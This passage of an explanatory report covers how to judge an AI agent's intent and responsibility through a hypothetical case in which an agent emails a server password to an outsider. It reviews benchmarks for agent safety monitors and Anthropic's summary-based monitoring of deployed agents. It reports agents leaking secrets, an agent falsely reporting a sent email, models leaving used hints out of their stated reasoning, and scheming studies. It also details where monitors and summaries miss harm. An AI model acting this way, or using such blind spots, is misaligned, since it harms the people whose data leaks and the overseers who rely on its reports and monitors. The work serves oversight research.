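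The language-model tests consist of a few single conversations, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet the assumptions behind their definition. Their mathematics also covers only a single decision, so to apply it to a run with hundreds of tool calls, a reviewer has to treat the agent as having chosen one policy for the whole run.

### What the law adds

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) bases its definitions on criminal law, mainly English, which does not excuse people for harm just because it was a by-product of what they wanted. Its main example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect insurance on the plane. He does not want to kill the passengers, but knows that they will die if the bomb explodes. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), extends two earlier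 definitions to cover such cases. Ward and colleagues build on definitions of the same kind, but acknowledge that their own covers only direct intent, in which the agent wants the outcome.

Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it had an alternative, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The result needn't be likely. An assassin who takes a very long shot intends to kill, even if he misses. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it thought the effect was almost certain, either from the action itself or once its intended result came about. The second condition covers a man who plants an unreliable bomb that would kill people as a side effect of his plan. He obliquely intends the deaths even though the bomb might fail, because they were almost certain if his plan worked.

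On this account, the thorough agent may have obliquely intended the leak. Pat was almost certain to receive the password if the report arrived, so whether the agent intended the leak depends on whether it recognised the text as a password.

One clause in Ashton's definition of direct intent looks too broad. It lets a reviewer infer that an agent aimed at a result if the agent had another action that it expected to be less likely to cause that result. This inference is sensible when a man fires a gun at someone's head. Read literally, though, the clause would make nearly every foreseen side effect directly intended, because the agent could usually have avoided it by doing something else, as the thorough agent could have by leaving the password out.

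Criminal law also has grades of fault below intent. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many US states have adapted, defines four grades of fault in all. The table follows Ashton's account of them and uses invented versions of the report email as examples.

| Grade | State of mind | Version of the report email | Evidence a log would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the conscious object | The agent included the password so that Pat could log in | Reasoning that gives Pat's access as a reason, or reruns in which securing his access changes the report |
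| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain | The agent recognised the password and knew Pat would get it, but wanted a complete report | Signs that it recognised both the password and the outside address before sending |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The agent noted that the notes might contain secrets and sent them unchecked | A stated risk with no check after it, and a standard for acceptable risk |
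| Negligence | No awareness of a risk that it should have noticed | The agent copied the notes without recognising the password | The policy it received, and what a competent agent would have noticed |

A tool result that contains the password shows only that the text was available to the agent. Evidence that the agent knew what the text was has to come from what the agent did with it, such as labelling it "server password" in the report. Ward and colleagues turned to behaviour because it is difficult to examine what a real AI system believes about the world. Ashton's view in 2021 that algorithms would be easier to judge than people in this respect, because investigators can look inside them, was optimistic for language models.

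Applying the lower grades requires less evidence about the agent's mind but more agreement about standards. Ashton leaves open whether to compare an algorithm with a reasonable person or a reasonable algorithm. He also points out that small risks add up when a task is automated. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of including a secret in any one report, a company that used it to write 5,000 reports would have a 99.3% chance of at least one leak.

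### Intentions as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 account of intention is about plans more than single choices. He treats an intention as a commitment that organises what the agent does next. As *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises it, an agent with an intention has to work out how to achieve it, and tracks whether its attempts succeed. The agent need not intend every side effect it expects. Its intentions also have to be consistent with each other. In Ashton's example, someone in London who intends to fly to Los Angeles tomorrow can't also intend to fly to Shenzhen tomorrow.

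This makes the later steps of a run useful evidence. Suppose the company's mail server strips the password from the report and notifies the agent. An agent that intended only to deliver the report has succeeded and can stop. If the agent instead sends the password again in the body of a second email, or splits it across two messages, it is treating the missing password as a problem to solve. A reviewer looking for commitments would need to search an episode or a whole run for retries, workarounds and to-do lists. A run without obstacles may contain little evidence of this kind.

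Not every definition of intent requires a plan. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that someone acts with intent if they want a result, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A single tool call could therefore satisfy his definition.

Ashton defines intentions about the future in terms of commitment. An agent has what he calls ulterior intent if it is committed to acting in a certain way if a certain situation arises, and would then intend the result. He notes that this is awkward for AI systems that no longer learn after release, because a system that would commit a crime in some possible situation might count as attempting that crime from the day of its release.

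### Do these words fit language models?

All of these definitions assume that an agent has something like beliefs and aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict in this way.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) objects that this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence of real agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but isn't the ability itself. He answers the objection that a language model is only an algorithm by pointing out that people are also physical systems in which neurons fire, yet they still vote and keep promises for reasons. List asks which states make a difference to the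 action. An intention makes the difference if the agent would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in slightly different circumstances. This is close to what Ward and colleagues test.

Sceptics think such language claims too much. *AI and World Models* (2026) denies that language models have any beliefs and calls the intentional stance dangerous for users, who ascribe mental states to anything that converses with them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious and finds no strong evidence of genuine intentionality or agency. A popular version of the objection is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that produces text that statistically fits its input. List replies, following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that training a system to predict text could still produce internal states that work as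 beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. Whether this has happened is largely an empirical question, and the fact that the training is statistical doesn't settle it.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raise a more practical objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on scheming by AI models, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers read meaning into striking anecdotes until one of them, Herbert Terrace, counted the signs systematically and found that trainers had been prompting the animals. Summerfield and colleagues find similar habits in AI research. For example, one study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opposing program, although they might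 just have been bad moves. The paper also compares a language model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about the actor's own desires.

The comparison with an actor is a good reason not to infer a lasting character from one run, but a weaker reason to ignore what happened in that run, since an agent with working tools sends a real email whatever role it is playing. A reviewer can say that the agent acted with a certain aim in this run without saying that the underlying model has that aim elsewhere. Even this narrower claim may be hard to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often useful, but notes that changes in context easily alter what a language model seems to believe, and that a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

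The dispute affects what a reviewer can put in an incident report. Someone who accepts List's view could write that the agent kept the password in because it believed Pat needed it, if that explained its behaviour better than the alternatives. A strict sceptic would write only that the sentence "Pat will need the server login" appears in the transcript before the call that wrote the file. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, takes a middle course by saying that AI agents "want" things in a purely behaviourist sense, without implying that anything feels thwarted when they fail. A reviewer could likewise write that the agent included the password when the notes didn't mention Pat's access, and left it out when they said he already had the login. This wording is probably the most useful, because both sides can check it. Summerfield and colleagues would reasonably also want to know the number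 of reruns and the control condition.

### Which description should decide the review?

None of the definitions settles which level of description should govern a safety review. The operation level has the advantage that a computer can enforce permissions there. An operating system can refuse to open a file or a connection before any harm occurs, without any theory of what the agent was thinking. But the agent in the report-email example needed all six operations for its job. Blocking them would have left the company without a report, and a reviewer who looked only at permissions would find nothing wrong.

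A reviewer could instead rely on the agent's own plan, which states its reasons. Ashton, like Ward and colleagues, judges intent by the world as the agent understood it, and only the plan separates the thorough agent from the helpful one. But a stated plan can be incomplete or misleading. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models often switched to an answer after receiving a hint, but mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of those cases. An agent could also clear itself by describing its purpose innocently, like Anscombe's man at the pump, who says he was only doing his job. And a careless agent's plan contains no harm, so a reviewer who relied on the plan would never find negligence.

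Judging an agent by its authorised task and the outcome gives priority to the victim. Pat had a password he should not have had, whatever the agent was thinking. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defends a version of this approach. It argues that a system can be correct at every step and still drift outside its authority, so one should judge whole behavioural episodes against the agent's mandate, the revocable authorisation to act on someone's behalf. The paper is theoretical, with no experiments, and focuses more on authority than on damage. Judging whole episodes is also risky, since the episode labels in the report-email example hid the password completely. The main objection to judging by outcomes is that they depend on luck. If Pat's mailbox had been full, nobody would have received the password, but the agent's behaviour would have been exactly the same. Conversely, a surgical robot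 whose patient dies in a necessary operation has caused a death without doing anything wrong.

The remaining option is to assess harm at one level and intent at another. Criminal law already requires proof of both a prohibited act and a state of mind, and the evidence for each is often in different parts of a log. But a reviewer could mistakenly combine a harmful description from one level with an intention from another. For example, the thorough agent intentionally sent the report, and sending it disclosed a password, but it doesn't follow that the agent intentionally disclosed the password.

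A reviewer can guard against this by first writing down the harmful outcome, such as "Pat has the server password", and then asking whether the agent aimed at it, foresaw it, ignored a risk of it or should have noticed the risk. With this precaution, using different levels seems the best of the four answers, though it makes reviews slower and can produce two findings where a manager wanted one verdict. It also suits Ward and colleagues' method, which requires naming an outcome before testing whether the agent intended it.

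### The agent, the user and the companies

A finding about the agent's intent doesn't establish who is responsible for the harm. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains that current law treats AI as software or property. An AI agent has no legal personhood and can't have a guilty mind, so a court can't convict it. Ashton adds that a person can be guilty of helping someone else commit a crime only if the other party committed one, which an AI agent can't do.

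Krook describes a "responsibility gap" (a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004), in which neither the developer nor the user who wrote the prompt can predict what the agent will do, and the agent can't bear responsibility itself. This seems too pessimistic for the report email. Nobody could have predicted this particular leak, but a company that gives an agent its project notes and access to external email can foresee leaks of this kind.

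How much this counts against the company depends on the standard of responsibility. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts two. The first requires a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts. The second requires only that someone caused the damage and should have avoided a reasonably foreseeable consequence. A user who asked for a weekly report and didn't know about the password would not be responsible by the first standard. The company that left a password in the notes and let the agent send attachments anywhere might well be responsible by the second. The developer might be too, if it knew that its model tended to copy secrets and didn't warn customers. If the user had told the agent to include the password, the user's own intent would matter most, and the agent would be closer to a tool.

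The agent's aims can still be evidence about the people behind it. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using a system's goal-directedness to infer the mental state of its developer and deployer. For instance, a system built to "maximize user engagement at all costs" might be evidence that they were reckless or negligent. Ashton says more cautiously that an algorithm's intent may be useful evidence of its owner's intent but doesn't prove it. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case about cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate, a Singapore court looked at what the programmer had in mind when writing the trading program. The court could do this because the program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. An agent's choice of what to put in a report would be much harder to trace to something a programmer had in mind.

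*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down, from the principal, on whose behalf it acts. The paper makes the principal answerable for the agent's behaviour while a mandate is in force. In the report-email example, the principal is arguably the company, even though an employee typed the request. If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor may be the owner. An incident report should therefore record who gave each instruction, who set the permissions and who could have stopped the run.

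Krook proposes closing the gap by changing the law. Users would face strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when the risk is common knowledge. People who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards could be charged with offences based on intent. Developers would face strict liability for public harm and systemic risks. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide what an agent or its user intended, but they could punish a user who had taken every reasonable precaution.

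Responsibility is harder to trace when several agents work together. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the chain of responsibility may have no single logical end, although blame could shift towards whoever ran the agents if there is evidence that their policies were negligent. If one agent had copied the password into a shared file and another had emailed the file to Pat, a reviewer might find that neither had intended the leak. The company would still have to explain why it let one agent send out another's writing unchecked.

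## Benchmarks that judge single steps and whole runs

Anyone who builds a benchmark for agent safety must choose a level of description, because each run needs a label to score monitors against. Several groups published such benchmarks in 2026, along with guard models, which are monitors trained to tell safe conduct from unsafe. These groups disagree about whether a run can be unsafe when every step is safe.

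### Two definitions of an unsafe run

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, hold that it can. They call this pattern safety drift:

safe(aₜ | contextₜ) = true for every step t, yet the run violates a safety property

Here aₜ is the action at step t, and contextₜ is its immediate context. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a family of guard models from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, rules this out by definition. For a run with steps s₁ to sₙ,

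the run is unsafe ⇔ Unsafe(sᵢ) = true for at least one i

In the report-email example, a judge who sees each tool call alone may approve all three. Reading the notes was part of the job, company policy doesn't forbid writing a password into a local file, and the call that sent the email named an attachment without showing its contents. The any-step rule then labels the run safe even though Pat has the password, and the run is a case of drift under Dhodapkar and Pishori's definition. But a judge who has read the notes and the report will call the email unsafe. The any-step rule then labels the run unsafe, and it no longer counts as drift because one of its steps was unsafe in context.

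The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the agent writes the password into a draft, but notices and deletes it before sending the report. A strict judge might call the draft unsafe, which would make the whole run unsafe under the any-step rule, even though nothing leaked.

| What happened | Any-step rule | Test of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sent the password; judge saw each call alone | Safe | Violation |
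| Agent sent the password; judge saw the full history | Unsafe | Violation |
| Agent deleted the password before sending; judge called the draft unsafe | Unsafe | No violation |

Much of the conflict is therefore about how much the judge of a step is allowed to know. When a particular step completes a violation, a judge with the full history can call that step unsafe. Blaming one step works less well for limits on totals. If an agent may send a supplier at most four customer records and sends five in separate emails, the fifth email completes the violation but is no worse than the other four. Omissions are even harder to pin on one step. An agent that stops without deleting a temporary file it should have deleted has broken a rule without taking any unsafe step, unless its closing message counts as one.

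Dhodapkar and Pishori's experiment suggests that pure drift is less common than their definition implies. A language model that saw one action at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, flagged something in 53% of the violating runs and 38% of the safe ones. Some of the flags in the violating runs were therefore probably noise, but others may have marked a step that looked wrong by itself.

### Combining step verdicts into a run verdict

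The any-step rule is simple, but it accumulates false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags a safe step with probability p, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags a safe run of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of safe steps and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 9% of safe runs with nine steps, 21% with 24 steps and 95% with 300 steps. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so these figures are only a guide, but a monitor that seems accurate on single steps can still be unusable on long runs.

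SafetyDrift carries a running state from step to step instead. The state is a triple (d, t, r), where d is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, t is the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and r is whether its actions can be undone. After an action with values (d′, t′, r′), the state becomes

(max(d, d′), max(t, t′), r′)

The agent can't undo reading a password, so d never falls. Twelve rules, applied in order, assign each triple one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, access to credentials is rated elevated, and an irreversible network action after that access is rated violated.

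Under these rules, the result for the report email depends on how someone has marked the notes. If the file is marked as containing credentials, the run becomes elevated when the agent reads it and violated when the agent sends the email. If the file is marked only as internal, the run goes from safe to mild and stays there, so the leak isn't counted as a violation. The rules also don't distinguish a leaked password from a carefully cleaned report. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their classifier doesn't inspect email bodies, and that this may inflate the number of violations in communication tasks.

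The violation predictions are based on 357 runs, averaging 8.3 steps, in which Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, attempted 40 tasks in a simulated environment. A matrix P, estimated from 285 of these runs, gives the probability of moving from one level to another in a single step. The chance of a violation within h steps, starting from level i, is the entry of Pʰ in row i and the "violated" column. From the mild level, the chance of a violation within five steps was 46% overall and 85% in communication tasks. In system administration and code debugging, it was below 5% from every level.

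They also conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. Their model leads to this conclusion because it has no state for a finished task, so an agent can only stay where it is or move up. They accept that real agents finish and stop, and base their monitor on the five-step figures.

The monitor did well on the 72 held-out runs, detecting 94.7% of violations with false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs and an average of 3.7 steps' warning. However, violation rates differed so much between the four kinds of task that a much simpler rule would have done about as well. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs counted as violations, compared with only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without looking at what the agent did, would have caught 97% of all the violations and flagged 12% of the safe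 runs. It would also have given its warning before the first step. The experiment shows that the type of task strongly predicted violations under these labels, but provides little evidence that tracking the agent's state added anything.

### Labels for finished runs

AgentDoG's guard models read a completed run and label it safe or unsafe. *AgentDoG* tests them on an early version of the ATBench benchmark, which has 500 runs, half of them unsafe. Four language models voted on each label, and two human experts independently reviewed the 227 runs where the models disagreed. Human reviewers also checked a fifth of the unanimous labels and confirmed them all. The smallest guard, with 4 billion parameters, labelled 92.8% of the runs correctly. Llama Guard 3, an older guard from Meta, found only 6.8% of the unsafe runs. Its standard prompt tells it to assess only the last message in a conversation,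 so it was in effect judging the agent's closing message.

The current version of *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 synthetic runs with an average of nine turns. A planning program picks a source of risk, a type of failure and a type of harm, and language models then write the user's request, the tool calls, the results and the replies. In some runs, the danger is planted in an early episode and triggered in a later one. Five reviewers from the team read every run and changed 5 of the safe-or-unsafe labels and 165 of the more detailed labels.

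Annotators give each unsafe run in ATBench exactly three detailed labels in a fixed order. They first choose the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe, then the main unsafe behaviour, and finally the main harm. For the report email, the earliest factor would probably be the agent's own failure. The behaviour could be an unauthorised disclosure, poor planning or misuse of the email tool, and the harm could be to confidentiality or to the server's security. Several of these descriptions are true, but the annotator can choose only one of each kind, so the record would probably omit the company's decision to leave a password in the notes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single label may miss other valid interpretations when there are several causes.

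People also found these labels hard to choose. When three annotators independently labelled 50 unsafe ATBench runs, they agreed with the official label 85% of the time on both the source and the harm, but 67% on the behaviour. The best model chose the official behaviour label in 16.5% of cases. Disagreement over labels explains some of this low score, but clearly not most of it.

On the simpler question of whether a run was safe, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 detected 87% of the unsafe runs, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash detected 71% of the unsafe runs and flagged about 18% of the safe ones. Which model is better depends on how the harm from a missed leak compares with the burden of a needless review.

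Many of ATBench's dangers come from malicious users, planted instructions or faulty tools. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) instead covers agents that go wrong when nobody is attacking them, as in the report email. It has 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, with 978 individual steps marked as risky. Sixty of the runs are reconstructions based on patterns from a company's internal safety audits, and the rest are synthetic. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 synthetic candidates, and the benchmark includes only those that all three accepted. This makes the labels more reliable but probably leaves out many of the ambiguous cases that a reviewer would find hardest.

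HINTBench sorts risky steps by checking, in order, whether the user authorised the action, whether the system could support it, whether the agent had evidence for its factual claims, whether it followed the required procedure, and whether it kept track of what had already happened. Sending Pat the password would probably fail the authorisation check. An agent that falsely reported sending an email successfully would fail the tracking check.

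Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best detection score on HINTBench's synthetic runs. Its published scores imply that it detected about 88% of the unsafe runs and flagged 24% of the safe ones. Models were much worse at finding the risky step and naming its exact type. The best model scored 37.9 out of 100 on this task, while trained people scored 73.2. The scoring is generous, because a prediction counts as a match if it falls within three steps of the marked one. In a run as short as the report email, almost any step would qualify.

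### When the warning comes

As with AgentTrust and AgentCanary, a verdict on a proposed step can stop an email, which a verdict on a finished run comes too late to do. The step judge can't see the email's consequences or what the agent would have done next, but with access to the notes, the report and the instruction, it has most of the context it needs.

HINTBench measures how much worse monitors do when they can't see the rest of a run. Wang and colleagues cut off 400 unsafe runs just after the first risky action and mixed them with 400 harmless partial runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate fell to about 40%, and its false-alarm rate fell to 6.5%. Much of the evidence of danger apparently came from the missing part of the run. The test may even be too easy, because the first risky action has already happened, whereas a monitor that blocks actions has to judge them beforehand.

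The detection and false-alarm rates in the table for HINTBench and ATBench are calculated from published accuracy scores.

| Monitor | Test | What it saw | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift monitor | Dhodapkar and Pishori | The run so far | 95% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku | Same runs | One action at a time | 53% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku | Same runs | Action plus a three-action window | 58% | 47% |
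| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HINTBench | Whole run | 88% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HINTBench | Run up to first risky action | 40% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | ATBench, 1,000 runs | Whole run | 87% | 40% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | ATBench, 500 runs | Whole run | 96% | 10% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | ATBench, 1,000 runs | Whole run | 89% | 61% |

More context doesn't always help. When Dhodapkar and Pishori added the three most recent actions as context, Claude Haiku's false alarms rose more than its detections. Their comparison favours their own monitor, which uses the same tool-level rules that produced most of the labels. Haiku might have been scored with a miss even when it correctly recognised that an email contained nothing sensitive.

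In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to judge actions before they run. To make the training data, they generated an unsafe run in which one action is marked as the start of the danger. They kept everything before that action and wrote two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finishes the task safely. They also added an unrelated harmless run that uses the same tools. In the report-email example, the training data would contain the same notes followed by a leak in one run, a refusal in another and a clean report in a third. It would also include unrelated harmless emails, so the guard would have to learn more than that sending email is dangerous.

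Zheng and colleagues then put StepGuard between an agent and its tools in two tests of planted instructions. Compared with no guard, StepGuard reduced the average rate of successful attacks by 77.3% and the agent's success at its ordinary tasks by 2.8 percentage points. These results are more useful evidence for blocking actions than accuracy on stored runs, because the guard's verdicts changed what the agent could do next.

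Monitors can also fail by stopping a run too early. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores monitors on 1,139 runs, each with two marked turns. The earliest-signal turn contains the first observable hint of danger, and continuing past the trigger turn would lead to irreversible harm. GPT-4o marked the turns and risk types, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled them again independently. Human checkers agreed with the resulting labels 90.4% of the time. To get a perfect score on a run, a monitor must interrupt at or after the earliest-signal turn but before the trigger turn, and identify which of 13 kinds of risk the run involves.

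GPT-4o had the highest rate of perfect interruptions among 16 models, at 40.7%, though it may have benefited from having written many of the labels. It interrupted too early in 31% of runs and too late in less than 1%. On average, the 16 models interrupted too early in 47% of runs. Most of these models were old by late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Sun and colleagues also found that many open models relied on alarming words and mostly lost their ability to anticipate danger when neutral wording replaced those words.

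These early interruptions seem to conflict with HINTBench, where monitors missed most of the danger in partial runs. One likely reason is that monitors decide only once in HINTBench, but on every turn until the first interruption in PASTABench, so false alarms accumulate there as they do under the any-step rule. Every PASTABench run is also designed to end in a hazard, so the benchmark measures premature warnings but not false alarms on harmless runs.

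*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses three markers instead of two. The signal is the first step at which the risk is visible, the boundary is the step that violates policy, and the last preventable step is the latest at which intervening can still prevent the harm. The monitor can continue, ask for clarification or stop. Training rewards it most for continuing before the signal, asking between the signal and the boundary, and stopping from the boundary onwards.

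In the report-email example, the signal comes when the agent proposes writing the password into the report. Asking the user at that point earns 1 point, stopping earns half a point and continuing loses 1. The email is both the boundary and the last preventable step, so only stopping earns points there. This rule seems too strict, since asking whether Pat should have the password would also delay the email.

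Separating the boundary from the last preventable step is useful when a breach comes before any damage. If company policy also banned passwords in local reports, the agent would cross the boundary by writing the file, but a monitor could still prevent the leak. If a monitor blocked the email itself, PASTABench, which requires an interruption before the trigger turn, would count the block as late, but StepSafe would count it as in time.

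Gu and colleagues summarise performance with Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. StepSafe scored 53.0 across five benchmarks, against 46.2 for the comparison guard. A score of 53 could come from 90% detection with 37% false alarms, or from 60% with 7%, so a company couldn't tell from the score alone whether its reviewers could handle the alerts.

### Which conduct counts as unsafe

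If a guard blocks the email to Pat, the agent has tried to send a password but hasn't sent it. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counts only violations that the agent carried out. StepGuard and StepSafe have to judge proposed actions, because they act before anything happens. Counting executed actions is the best way to tell whether the agent and its guard together caused harm. But it would make a reckless agent look safe whenever the guard stopped it, so a reviewer who wants to judge the agent should count blocked proposals separately.

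An agent can also break a rule without achieving the harmful goal. Zhang and colleagues gave agents "skills" (reusable instructions for ordinary tasks) and then sent the agents harmful requests. Of 151 runs that had been safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent never completed the harmful goal, so a benchmark that counted only completed goals would have missed them.

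The rules for judging an agent's reasoning are less consistent. *AgentDoG* lists an agent's thoughts among the places where unsafe behaviour can arise, but the human reviewers of its disputed cases required observable evidence, not mere intent. HINTBench instructs monitors to judge what the agent did and what it claimed, including claims in its reasoning. Neither rule determines whether an agent had intent as Ward and colleagues or Ashton define it. The helpful agent's run and the thorough agent's run would both be judged unsafe, and would most likely get the same detailed labels.

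In ATBench, a malicious instruction doesn't make a run unsafe if the agent refuses, ignores or safely handles it. Zheng and colleagues' StepGuard reports separately whether a source of risk is present and whether the agent's conduct is unsafe, much as AgentCanary separates awareness of a risk from the outcome. Separate findings are better than a single verdict because a reviewer may want to know about an attack that failed. SafetyDrift comes closest to penalising exposure, since it permanently raises the agent's risk level when the agent reads a secret, even if the agent does nothing with it.

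### Whether scores carry over

A good score on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence about performance on another. The accuracy of AgentDoG's smallest guard fell from 92.8% on the 500-run ATBench to 64.0% on the 1,000-run version, mainly because it flagged many more safe runs as unsafe. Both versions use the same definition of unsafe, so a change in the data was enough to cause the drop. The developers had built the 500-run version with the same method as the guard's training data, but with different tools.

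Changing the level of description can have a similar effect. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the same AgentDoG guard averaged 74.1% accuracy on whole runs and 52.5% on single steps. TS-Guard, a model built to judge individual tool calls, was more accurate on steps (84.0%) than on runs (71.5%). StepGuard scored 83.0% on runs and 84.8% on steps, but it had been trained on both tasks.

A monitor that flags nearly every run can also look accurate. On HINTBench, AgentDoG's 7-billion-parameter guard classified 73.3% of the runs correctly, but the published scores imply that it flagged 126 of the 136 safe ones. About three-quarters of the runs were unsafe, so flagging every run would have been slightly more accurate.

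The benchmarks aren't independent of one another either. AgentDoG, ATBench and StepGuard all come from groups at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and share a list of risk types. Gu and colleagues built StepSafe's training data partly from AgentDoG's runs and had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, label them. If the shared list or the labelling model misses a kind of risk, a new guard can learn to miss it too and still score well.

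The benchmark runs are unlike most of the runs a company would review. ATBench's runs averaged nine turns and HINTBench's averaged 24 steps, while a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls. Monitors can also fail in additional ways on very long transcripts. Unsafe runs are far more common in these benchmarks than they are likely to be in practice. If 10 of a company's 10,000 runs were unsafe, a monitor with AgentDoG's best rates from the table, 96% detection and 10% false alarms, would catch nine or ten of them but also send reviewers about 1,000 safe runs.

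## Monitoring deployed agents through summaries and action sequences

A monitoring benchmark contains a few hundred or a few thousand labelled runs, but a company with a popular agent has far more runs, all unlabelled, and too few reviewers to read most of them. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a feature that let its Claude models operate a computer. It expected some spam and fraud, but also thought other risks might become apparent only after the release.

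### A summary of summaries

Most monitors at the time scored each interaction separately. A set of separate scores says little about what a user did over a hundred interactions, so Anthropic developed a method called hierarchical summarization. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads one interaction, which consists of a prompt and Claude's response. It writes a structured summary of the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the language used. This reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to a few hundred.
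2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a "usage summary". This divides the user's activity into types and analyses the potential harms.
3. The model also assigns a harm grade, following written definitions and examples. It can grade one interaction or the whole pattern.
4. The usage summary cites interactions that represent the pattern.
5. A person reads the summaries with worrying grades, checks the cited interactions and decides whether the user broke the rules. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

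An agent's prompt grows with every step, so an interaction may cover a single step or most of a run. Interactions therefore don't all fall at the same level of description. A usage summary covers many runs by one user, so it describes activity at the campaign level.

The instructions list kinds of harm to look for, but also require the model to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which weren't on the list. A monitor trained only on listed harms could easily have missed them.

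### Harm that no single run contains

Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with large numbers of fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases. A reviewer could read every operation in a click-farm run without finding a violation, because the harm comes from the number of clicks and their purpose.

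Each of the five reports in the report-email campaign was harmful by itself, but the click farm's harm appears only at the campaign level. Even there, the reviewer has to infer it, since a company testing its own advertisements might also generate hundreds of clicks. Knowing who owns the websites would help.

Anthropic also groups its records with a system called Clio, which extracts "facets" from each conversation and then clusters similar conversations across many users. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) compares Clio to Google's tracking of search trends. Anthropic used it to monitor questions about elections in 2024. Clio shows which kinds of use are common, whereas hierarchical summarization gives enough detail about individual users to support a warning or a ban.

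Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that by August 2025 the company was also using hierarchical summarization to look for harmful cyber activity. It gives automated influence operations as another harm that may be visible only in aggregate. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) groups its cases by the people responsible, with internal labels for "Generative Threat Groups", the actors Anthropic has observed abusing AI. An investigator can use such a label to connect runs that a summary of one account would not link.

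### How Anthropic checked the summaries

Before relying on the summaries, members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared a varied sample of them with the original prompts and responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the summaries, and the sample included real use and internal tests. The team members rated each summary for accuracy, meaning that it contained no invented content, and for completeness. They found 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. A rating of "Mostly" accurate or complete was enough to pass, which allowed for minor deficiencies.

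These results come from the company that built the system, and Sumers and colleagues call the work early research. The figures are good enough for finding repeated behaviour. If six of a user's 300 interaction summaries (2%) left out something important, a click farm would still be obvious from the other 294, but a single leaked password could easily be what one of those six omitted. The completeness rate might also be lower for harmful interactions in which the important detail is one line of a long file.

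Usage summaries were harder to check because they contain more inference. A reviewer first read the summary and, if they agreed that it indicated a possible violation, read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues say the summaries were "highly reliable" but give no percentage. They also compared the harm grades with the reviewers' decisions and used the results to improve the instructions, but they published no scores.

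This procedure is good at catching false accusations but much less likely to catch a harmful user whose usage summary looks innocent, because reviewers opened the originals only after a summary raised suspicion. The same limitation applies to the finding that the worst conduct by anyone other than known testers was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

### Why CUAHarm found a smaller benefit

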